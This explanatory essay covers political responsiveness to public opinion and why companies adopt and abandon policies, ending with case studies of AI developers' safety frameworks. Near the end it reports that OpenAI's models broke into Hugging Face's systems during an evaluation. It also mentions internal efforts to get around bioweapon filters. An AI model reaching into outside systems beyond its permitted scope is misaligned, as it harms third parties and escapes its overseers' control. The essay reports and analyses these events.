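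In a 2010 essay, Lehman makes an exception for the rare politicians who shift the window themselves, calling them "true leaders". This exception makes his claim that politicians follow the public hard to test, because politicians who defy public opinion count as true leaders if they survive the next election and as evidence for the claim if they lose. Political scientists avoid this circularity by measuring public opinion separately from what governments do.

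### Policy tends to move the public's way, slowly

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in public opinion with changes in policy in the United States from 1935 to 1979. They found 357 significant changes in Americans' policy preferences and checked what had happened to the policy about a year later. It had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 per cent of cases and in the opposite direction in 22 per cent, and in most of the rest it had not moved. So when policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two times in three, compared with the one in two expected by chance.

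Policy matched public opinion more closely when the change in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion, but they warned against concluding that democratic responsiveness pervades American politics.

Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, used data on the American states from 1936 to 2014 and found that the more liberal a state's public was, the more its policies later moved in a liberal direction, especially on social issues. Large shifts built up from small adjustments over many years. Responsiveness was weaker in the South, as MIT News reports, and didn't seem to depend on institutions such as direct democracy or campaign finance rules.

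Caughey and Warshaw found that party control accounted for only a fraction of policy's response to public opinion. They infer that much of the response came from officials already in office changing what they did. This supports Lehman, because individual politicians would not need to detect shifts in opinion if policy changed only when voters replaced one party with another.

Moving in the public's direction is different from giving the public what it wants. Political scientists often write the relationship as

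$$\text{Policy} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{Preferences} + e$$

where $\beta$ measures responsiveness, $\alpha$ is a constant lean towards more or less policy than people want, and $e$ covers every other influence. Suppose the publics of three states want school budgets of 50, 60 and 70, and their legislatures provide 20, 30 and 40. Responsiveness is perfect, because each extra unit of demand brings an extra unit of spending, yet no state gets the budget it wants.

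In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) found that state policies responded to public opinion but matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Matsusaka (2025) compared responsiveness to opinion with agreement with the majority, using 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that opponents later forced to a referendum. Legislators' responsiveness was an unreliable guide to how often they agreed with the majority.

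This is consistent with Lehman's theory, because a policy can be inside the window without being anyone's favourite. But it gives campaigners reason to doubt that a majority in the polls will produce a law.

### The public as a thermostat

Public support for a policy often falls after it becomes law, even when it passed because the public had come to accept it. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, an idea he later developed with Stuart Soroka. People ask for more of a policy when the government provides less than they want, and they stop asking, or ask for less, once it provides enough.

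Let $P^*$ be the amount of a policy that the public wants and $P$ the amount it has. What most surveys record is the difference between them, because they ask whether the government should do more or less:

$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

Suppose the government closes some fraction $b$ of that gap each year. If $P^*$ stays the same, then

$$R_{t+1} = (1-b)\,R_t$$

so demand for more fades as the government meets it. With $P^*$ at 60 and $P$ at 40, the public wants 20 more units. Raise the policy to 55 and it wants only 5 more. Raise it to 70 and it wants a cut of 10. A pollster who asked only about "more or less" would report that the public had turned against the policy, when its wishes hadn't changed at all.

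American defence spending is the classic case. In 1980 more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, that the country spent too little on defence. President Reagan then built up the armed forces, and by the middle of the decade fewer than one in five still said so. Immigration is a more recent case. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55 per cent in 2024, under President Biden, to 30 per cent in 2025, after Trump had returned to office and cracked down on it.

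The thermostat poses two problems for a theory of lasting shifts. First, campaigners may mistake a swing in $R$ for a move of the window. Rising support for "doing more" can mean that people's standards have changed, or only that the present government is doing less than the last one. In the second case, the support will vanish when the government changes. Second, a party that wins and pushes policy beyond $P^*$ creates demand to reverse that policy.

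The two theories are compatible if the campaign moves $P^*$. In the equations, a permanent rise in $P^*$ increases demand temporarily and raises the level of policy permanently. Evidence for a lasting shift would therefore be that people still accept the new level after they stop demanding more. American drunk-driving laws seem to fit, since no serious movement wants to weaken them.

Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, found that opinion behaves like a thermostat mainly on issues where the two parties regularly disagree. On a small group of other issues, including the roles of women and the rights of gay people, opinion moved in one direction for decades no matter who governed. The social-norms account fits these issues best, but they are probably a poor guide to what will happen on taxes or spending.

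$P^*$ is also hard to locate with surveys of this kind. Americans say they want more spending on "the poor" but less on "welfare", and spending questions seldom require respondents to choose where the money should come from. Even so, the timing of changes in opinion and policy supports Lehman. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), found that preferences changed before policy did, and that future policy changes did little to predict present preferences.

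### Whose opinion counts?

So far "the public" has meant everybody. The most widely quoted objection to this is that policy follows the opinions of affluent people, and appears to follow everyone else's only because the two groups usually agree. Enns and Wlezien describe earlier evidence that points the same way, including research by Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page, which found that business leaders had more influence than the general public on American foreign policy.

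Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the strongest case in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question, Gilens had already estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and recorded whether the government adopted the proposal within four years. He and Page then added the positions of powerful interest groups.

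When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens' views alone, those views seemed to matter a good deal, with an effect of 0.64. An effect of 1 would mean that going from the lowest to the highest level of support turned certain failure into certain adoption. When they put all the groups into one calculation, the effect of average citizens fell to 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. If this is right, changing ordinary people's opinions has almost no effect unless the affluent or the lobbies move too, and most of the social-norms account fails at its third link.

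Critics replied that the data can't support that conclusion. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, and the correlation between their preferences across these proposals is 0.94, so a small error in measuring either group's preferences can change which group appears to have influence. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which average citizens did have influence, and found that Gilens and Page's method greatly understated it. J. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) instead counted how often each group got its way when most middle-income people disagreed with most rich people. That happened on only about a tenth of the proposals, and the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those.

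The newest critique goes after a technique that Gilens had used in earlier work to get round the overlap, which was to look only at proposals where support differed between income groups by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each part of the data disappears when someone pools the parts. Four invented proposals show how:

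| Proposal | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| D | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The affluent support proposals A and B more than the poor do, while the poor support C and D more than the affluent do. Within each pair, the proposal with more support among the poor is more likely to pass. But across all four proposals, support among the poor has no relation to adoption. The average chance of passing is 30 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor are in favour. Among the affluent, higher support still goes with a higher chance of adoption when the four are combined. Gilens took a flat relationship like the one for the poor as a sign that the government ignores them.

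The example also shows that the correction proves little. A government that looked only at the affluent, and set the chance of adoption at half their support plus five points, would produce exactly this table. So would a government that weighted both groups equally, adding together a quarter of each group's support, plus ten points for any proposal the affluent liked more. Nobody could tell from the table which government had produced it. Enns agrees that Gilens's data cannot settle whether policy responds more to one income group than to another. Enns also finds that policy change does reflect the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of business and other interest groups.

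Andrew Gelman and Enns disagree about what the extra ten points would represent in practice. Gelman (2026), a statistician, questioned Enns in a blog post titled *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated …"?* He thought that a better chance of adoption for whatever the affluent prefer sounded close to what people already understood Gilens to have shown. Enns answered that the extra ten points can't reflect responsiveness, because policymakers have no data on the gap between income groups and no reason to legislate by it. Enns concludes that something else must be producing the extra points and would like political scientists to find out what.

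We can learn little about the very rich from this evidence. The 90th percentile in 2022 was a family income of just over $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Gelman still thinks that rich people have far more influence than others, and Enns suspects the same of the superrich, but a study of people at the 90th percentile cannot show whether they are right.

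A limit that matters more for the Overton window is that all these studies rely on survey questions, and pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under discussion. An idea so far outside the window that nobody raises it never enters the data. The research can therefore show whether public opinion helps decide among the proposals under discussion, but not who decides which proposals get discussed. Wealthy donors or party leaders could have a great deal of influence over that, and it wouldn't show up in the 1,779 questions.

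### What politicians think voters think

*A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan, 2026) introduces a debate over Wlezien's argument that responsiveness demands so much of voters and governments that it is surprising we observe as much of it as we do. The reply *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* lists, among these demands, that representatives must perceive public opinion correctly. Lehman thinks this is what politicians are good at.

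Politicians who try to follow the public can misjudge what it wants. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014, asking what share of their constituents supported policies on nine issues. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than surveys showed, and Republicans made the larger errors. Republicans and Democrats gave different answers even when they were estimating the views of the same district.

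Politicians outside the United States show the same bias. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and most overestimated how conservative the public was. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2023) used the same interviews in *Inaccurate Politicians* and found that politicians often got the majority view wrong and were hardly better at guessing it than ordinary citizens. The politicians also misjudged their own party's voters.

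Politicians have a partial defence, because they have to predict how people will vote after a campaign, while a survey records what people say before one. National polls regularly find that more than 80 per cent of Americans support background checks on gun buyers. Yet in 2016 Maine voters narrowly rejected a measure to extend those checks, and Nevada voters passed one with barely half the vote. A Maine legislator who had guessed that the public was split would have been right about the referendum, even though the polls showed broad support. But this can't explain why two politicians from different parties see the same district differently.

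Broockman and Skovron suspect that the errors come partly from which citizens contact their legislators. Republicans were especially likely to do so in those years, particularly when their legislator was also a Republican. Organised interests may have a similar effect. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) surveyed senior staff in Congress and found that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had a more distorted picture of their constituents. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions.

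Since the window depends on what officeholders believe about their voters, anyone who can distort those beliefs can move it. A few hundred letters might persuade a legislator that a district is angry about an issue it has barely noticed. A policy with wide but quiet support might look hopeless to every official who could act on it. In both cases the politician sincerely tries to follow public opinion, as Lehman predicts, but is mistaken about what voters think.

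An experiment suggests that telling legislators what their constituents think can change how they vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico residents about a proposed tax rebate and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. This is some of the most direct evidence that politicians follow public opinion when they know what it is, although it comes from one vote in one small chamber.

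Getting politicians to look at opinion data is harder. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators free access to data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. The New Mexico legislators, by contrast, got a single relevant number shortly before a vote. A general offer of information gives a busy official little reason to revise anything, and perhaps some legislators would rather not know what their constituents think.

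### Voters who follow their leaders

Even if policy perfectly matched earlier public opinion, politicians might not be following the public. Suppose a president endorses a tariff in January, the endorsement persuades supporters to favour it by March, and Congress passes it in June. A researcher comparing the March poll with the June law would conclude that Congress had followed the public. Holmberg (1997) points out in *Dynamic Opinion Representation* that Page and Shapiro's study is open to this problem because it didn't examine how far political elites had shaped opinion before opinion affected policy.

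*What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) compared changes in opinion between pairs of surveys with what television news had broadcast in between. News commentators and experts appeared to move opinion strongly towards the positions they took. Popular presidents also tended to move opinion their way, but unpopular presidents did not. Interest groups tended to push opinion away from their own side, so a group that tries to shift the window by appearing on television may shift it the wrong way. These findings are correlations, however, and commentators may sometimes have voiced a change that was already under way.

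John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how a leader's position could spread. Most people have no settled view on most policies. They pick up arguments from politicians and the press, reject those that clearly come from the other side, and answer surveys based on whatever comes to mind. When leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share their view. When leaders split, those same people disagree with each other the most. During the Vietnam War, the Americans who followed politics most closely went from being the most likely to share the leaders' consensus to being the most divided as elite support for the war broke up.

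Gabriel Lenz tested the direction of influence in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated interviews with the same people. In the 2000 American presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, and Al Gore opposed it. If voters choose leaders by policy, people who learned where the candidates stood should have moved towards the candidate they agreed with. Lenz found little such movement; instead, these people kept their candidate and adopted his position on the issue.

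Trump had at different times supported both the liberal and the conservative side of some issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) could therefore tell some Republicans that he supported the liberal side of an issue and others that he supported the conservative side. On average, each group moved towards the position it was told he held. Because the researchers chose at random who heard which position, the respondents' earlier opinions cannot explain the difference between the groups.

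These findings contradict Lehman's view that politicians rarely move the window. A party leader can make a policy acceptable to millions of people just by endorsing it. But this works mostly on the leader's own side, and opponents who hear the endorsement may turn against the policy. Leaders therefore seem better at moving their own party's window than the country's. They also probably have less influence on issues such as abortion, where many voters already have firm opinions, than on the design of a pension scheme.

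### Views waiting for a politician

Lenz's voters changed their minds, but Vicente Valentim's *The Normalization of the Radical Right* (2024) describes how a politician could change people's public behavior just as abruptly without changing their private opinions. The theory builds on the kind of preference falsification that Bursztyn's Pittsburgh donors showed, and adds that it misleads politicians too.

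In Valentim's account, many voters at first hold radical-right views but hide them because of a norm against expressing them. Politicians judge demand by the views voters express, so they underestimate it. Able, ambitious politicians avoid the cause because it looks likely to end their careers, and leave it to people with fewer prospects. Those people run poor campaigns, which keeps the vote low and seems to confirm that few voters agree with them.

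This can last until a skilled politician realises that the hidden support is larger than it looks, perhaps because some event has exposed it, and campaigns openly to win it. If the politician does well, voters learn that others share their view, and other politicians learn that the position can win. More voters speak up, better candidates join, and the norm weakens further. In earlier research, Valentim found that people became more willing to admit supporting a radical-right party once it had entered parliament.

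Portugal looks like an example of a politician drawing on views that voters already held. For decades it had no successful radical-right party. In 2019 André Ventura, a former local candidate for the mainstream centre-right, founded one called Chega, which won 1.3 per cent of the vote that year and 18 per cent in 2024. Such a fast rise suggests that much of the demand already existed, but the election results alone can't rule out that Ventura persuaded people, or that scandals and discontent with the older parties drove them to him.

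In this theory, the politician appeals to beliefs that the public already holds but has not voiced, which is neither following the public nor changing its mind. Ventura's rivals may have been quite good at detecting the window as Lehman defines it, but Ventura gained by guessing what voters privately supported. Such guesses are risky because a politician who overestimates hidden support finds out only on election day, and few books are written about the candidates who guess wrong.

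### What is left of the third link

Lehman is right that legislators adjust to public opinion on subjects voters care about, usually over years and often without anyone losing a seat. But they adjust to their own impression of what voters think, and party leaders shape opinion far more often than he acknowledges.

An advocate could therefore get a law passed without first persuading the general public. One way is to change what officials believe about their constituents, either by showing them accurate polls or by flooding their offices with letters. Another is to win over a party leader and let the party's voters follow. Both are quicker, but they produce policies that are easier to undo. A legislator misled about the voters may learn the truth at the next election, and a policy that spreads through party loyalty is vulnerable to repeal when the other party wins.

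Showing that a campaign moved the window also requires evidence that opinion shifted before prominent politicians took up the cause, and that it shifted among people who don't simply take their cue from those politicians. A poll showing public support before a law passed isn't enough. Pollsters seldom start asking about an issue until politicians are already arguing over it, so for many celebrated campaigns nobody collected the evidence needed.

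## Why do companies copy one another's policies, and when do they drop them?

Companies copy one another because organisations they depend on expect it, because they are unsure what else to do, or because the people who run them have the same training. They tend to drop a copied policy once keeping it loses them business and nobody outside the company can make them keep it. Companies don't face voters as politicians do, so somebody else has to penalise them, and in the technology industry it has often been employees.

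### Three routes to the same policy

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field are so alike. Competition explains part of the similarity, because it eliminates firms that do things badly. But schools and charities also grow alike, and firms share habits that don't seem to earn them anything. DiMaggio and Powell called this tendency isomorphism and traced it to three kinds of pressure.

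Coercive pressure comes from organisations that a company depends on, such as a government or a large customer. It can be a law or something as mild as a funder's preference. DiMaggio and Powell mention egalitarian free schools that needed a "principal" because the district superintendent expected to deal with one.

Mimetic pressure, the pressure to copy others, comes from uncertainty. A manager who can't tell which practice works can cheaply copy one that looks successful, and has an excuse if it fails. In the late nineteenth century, Japan's government sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France and the navy in Britain, then modeled its own on them.

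Normative pressure comes from the professions. Managers who took the same degrees and move between the same employers tend to think the same arrangements are proper.

A practice can spread by copying even if it doesn't work. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) showed this in a study of American city governments, which adopted civil-service rules between 1880 and 1935. In states that didn't require the rules, a city's own characteristics predicted whether it adopted them early, but not whether it adopted them later. Presumably, by then a respectable city was expected to have such rules whether or not it needed them.

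Only some of this copying fits the social-norms account. Professional pressure creates social norms in Bicchieri's sense, but a supplier that adopts a safety code because its biggest customer demands one is just obeying the customer, and will probably drop the code when the customer loses interest.

Policies can also spread without making companies alike. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers confused diffusion with similarity, which is only one possible outcome of it. For example, twelve companies can publish documents with the same headings but promise quite different things.

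### Telling adoption from display

A company can also adopt a policy on paper and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argued that organisations adopt the structures society regards as proper because this brings them legitimacy and resources, even when those structures hinder the work. When they do, an organisation can keep the structure for show, let staff work as they need to, and avoid inspecting the results too closely.

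James Westphal and Edward Zajac (1998) found that share prices tended to rise when American companies announced that they would tie executives' pay to long-term results, whether or not they later did so.

Critics of AI companies use the word "safety-washing" for gaining a reputation for safety without reducing the danger. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) applied the word to research too. They found that many supposed safety tests mostly measured a model's general capability, so a company could report "safety progress" by building a more capable model.

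The most useful way to test whether a company has adopted a policy is to look at the first time it had more to lose by keeping the policy than by ignoring it. If the company gave up money or time, it had adopted the policy, at least to that extent. If it rewrote the rule just before the rule would have applied, the policy was closer to display. Years of compliance that required little sacrifice are weak evidence. It also matters whether outsiders could have caught a violation, since Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organisations to avoid inspection.

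On this test, openly repealing a policy is weak evidence that it once constrained the company. A company has less reason to repeal a rule that never constrained it, although its lawyers may want it removed in case someone sues over a broken promise.

### What a protest costs

Outsiders can make a company pay without passing a law. The best-known measurement is by King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, who looked at protests against American public companies that *The New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990. They wanted to know whether investors reacted, so they needed to separate the effect of a protest from the ordinary movement of the market. The usual way is to calculate an abnormal return,

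$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe how that company's shares normally move with the market. If the market rises by 1 per cent, a share that normally matches it stays flat, and a protest was in the news, the abnormal return is minus 1 per cent.

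Share prices fell by between 0.4 and 1.0 per cent, according to CJR's *To the Ramparts!* (2007). For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $40 million to $100 million. More coverage meant a larger fall. The researchers had expected bigger protests and boycotts to do more damage, but they found no effect of either, according to BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*. King concluded that a protester's best weapon is "the media giving the story a lot of space". Protests about workers or consumers did more damage than those about other subjects. Companies that had already been in the news a lot lost less, perhaps because investors had other information about them.

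These results are consistent with the view that publicity matters more than the number of protesters. But editors may choose to cover the protests that seem likely to hurt a company. A large company's shares also often move by more than half a per cent in an ordinary week, so a board could wait out a fall of that size. In a later study of boycotts, King (2008) found that press coverage made companies more likely to concede, especially if their reputation had already been declining.

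Shareholders can sell their shares or vote, but they seldom vote against a profitable product. In May 2019 a proposal that Amazon stop selling its facial recognition software to governments won 2.4 per cent of the vote. Customers can leave, but some of the largest customers for surveillance and military software are the agencies that protesters object to. A company is most vulnerable to pressure from the people it would have the most trouble replacing. For an AI company in the late 2010s, those people were its own engineers and researchers, whom every rival wanted to hire.

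### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The following month more than 3,000 employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract, and within a week the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai added that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

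The contract was small, about $9 million according to management, so giving it up proves little. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications. If Google was likely to lose anyway, it gave up less than the contract's full value by withdrawing.

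No industry norm supported Google's pledge. Microsoft and Amazon both said in 2018 that they would keep working with the Pentagon, and Palantir took over much of Maven. Google's pledge lasted almost seven years although its main rivals never made one, which suggests that Google's own staff were keeping it in place.

Their leverage then declined. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That spring about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter against military contracts, but they were a small fraction of the number who had signed in 2018. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November.

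On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". In the revised principles, Google still promised to respect international law and human rights.

That explanation is incomplete, because Google also had competitors for military work in 2018. Since then, the penalty from staff for taking such work had shrunk and the market for it had grown. Opinion about defence work had probably also softened after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nobody can tell from a single company how much each change contributed.

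### The pauses on police facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted facial recognition within four days. On the 8th, IBM told Congress it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. On the 10th, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software. On the 11th, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

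Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The same year, the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon disputed such findings for two years, then changed its policy two days after IBM did. The evidence about the software's errors hadn't changed that week, but being the last well-known seller had become more damaging.

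The pauses lasted longer than the news did, though with gaps:

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No general-purpose facial recognition | Won a British government biometrics contract in 2023 that included facial matching |
| Amazon | One-year moratorium on police use | Extended indefinitely in 2021; in 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition |
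| Microsoft | No sales to US police until a national law | No such law passed; in 2024 it barred US police from using its hosted OpenAI models for facial recognition |

IBM said that its British contract did not involve mass surveillance, and Amazon denied that the FBI project broke its moratorium. Both answers depend on narrow readings of the companies' promises, and outsiders had few ways to check either answer.

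The pauses had little effect on police forces, because specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already served much of the market and made no such promise. This helps to explain why the pauses lasted. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up a business that was minor for them, so they lost little when rivals refused to join. The norm held among companies with famous brands and other things to sell, but the practice it was aimed at continued mostly unchanged.

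### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It used if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

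Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success. It had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and it reports that both rivals adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

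This account of pressure from staff is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and the dates are also consistent with other influences. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from leading developers. Before its AI summit that November, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which gave them until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

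Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft. Copying Anthropic or trying to attract its recruits would not explain why they all published in those two weeks. By March, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with a framework. Several signatories still had none, and governments had no way to penalize them.

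Professional ties made the documents similar. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and METR's staff had developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy and advised companies on it. Uncertainty probably contributed too. Nobody knew what level of biological skill made a model dangerous, and a company could borrow the categories that Anthropic and OpenAI had used.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

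Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, though earlier versions had contained exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

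Other companies wrote similar exceptions into their main text. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That April OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

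Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of what others do and another for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, notes that Anthropic turned RAND Security Level 4, a demanding security standard, into an industry recommendation and dropped the commitment to pause, but did not lower any protection already in use.

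Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its capability thresholds ambiguous, because its models passed the quick biology tests but longer laboratory trials didn't settle whether the models were dangerous. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might not be able to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the top level of security is "currently not possible". The company was blunter about competition in the press. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

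Anthropic changed its commitment in response to a defection by rivals that it expected but had not yet seen. In the policy, it describes a world in which one developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, and acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The new policy does contain promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
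| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard that would be no costlier to copy | To make a serious effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises apply if Anthropic has a clear lead or if everyone in the industry is careful. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Other people would most want a firm commitment in such a race, but keeping one would also hurt the company most there.

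One threshold in the revised policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind models by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected rather than those it had. At this threshold, the policy lists security research, detailed logging of the company's own AI development, alignment assessments and an outside review of its published risk report. It does not require a delay unless one of the first two situations in the table applies. With OpenAI close behind or level, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon have such a model.

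Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive, and recalls that Anthropic employees never described their commitment as depending on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the company is giving up hard commitments, but thinks it is more honest to say so than to break them quietly later. The older exceptions suggest that the policy was always less firm than the commenter remembers, though readers could not have learned this from the summary at the front.

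One earlier change looks worse on the test of timing. In May 2025, eight days before it activated stricter safeguards for a new model, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that the few employees who might steal a model did not significantly affect the risks. That may be true, but the argument would be easier to believe if Anthropic had made this decision a year earlier.

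There is also evidence of real adoption. The safeguards activated that month included filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters to comply. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around these filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays bounties to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic assesses its own progress, and the roadmap's goals are not binding.

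OpenAI's framework was also changing. In the summer of 2026, its models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites that incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards before release.

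OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on security, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI would not have made these sacrifices for a policy that was only for show, though the Hugging Face incident might have led it to make them without any policy. Other reports suggest that OpenAI's policy was decoupled from its practice. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In September *The New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

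### Norms, rivals, regulators and marketing

Peer norms, competition, expected regulation and marketing could each produce a shelf of similar safety policies. They predict different things about what happens next.

Anthropic announced in a long public post that it was weakening its framework, and got hostile press coverage for it. If the frameworks were mainly marketing, we would expect companies to publicize them when adopting them but to weaken them quietly. Marketing better explains why companies publish the frameworks at all, and why the summaries sound firmer than the footnotes.

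Expected regulation explains the timing of the first wave of frameworks well, since companies published them when governments asked. Anthropic also gave the United States government's declining interest in safety rules as one reason for retreating. A company may also hope that its own rules will become law, as has partly happened in California and the European Union. But the threat of regulation can't be the only reason companies have frameworks, because American companies did not drop theirs altogether when the government lost interest.

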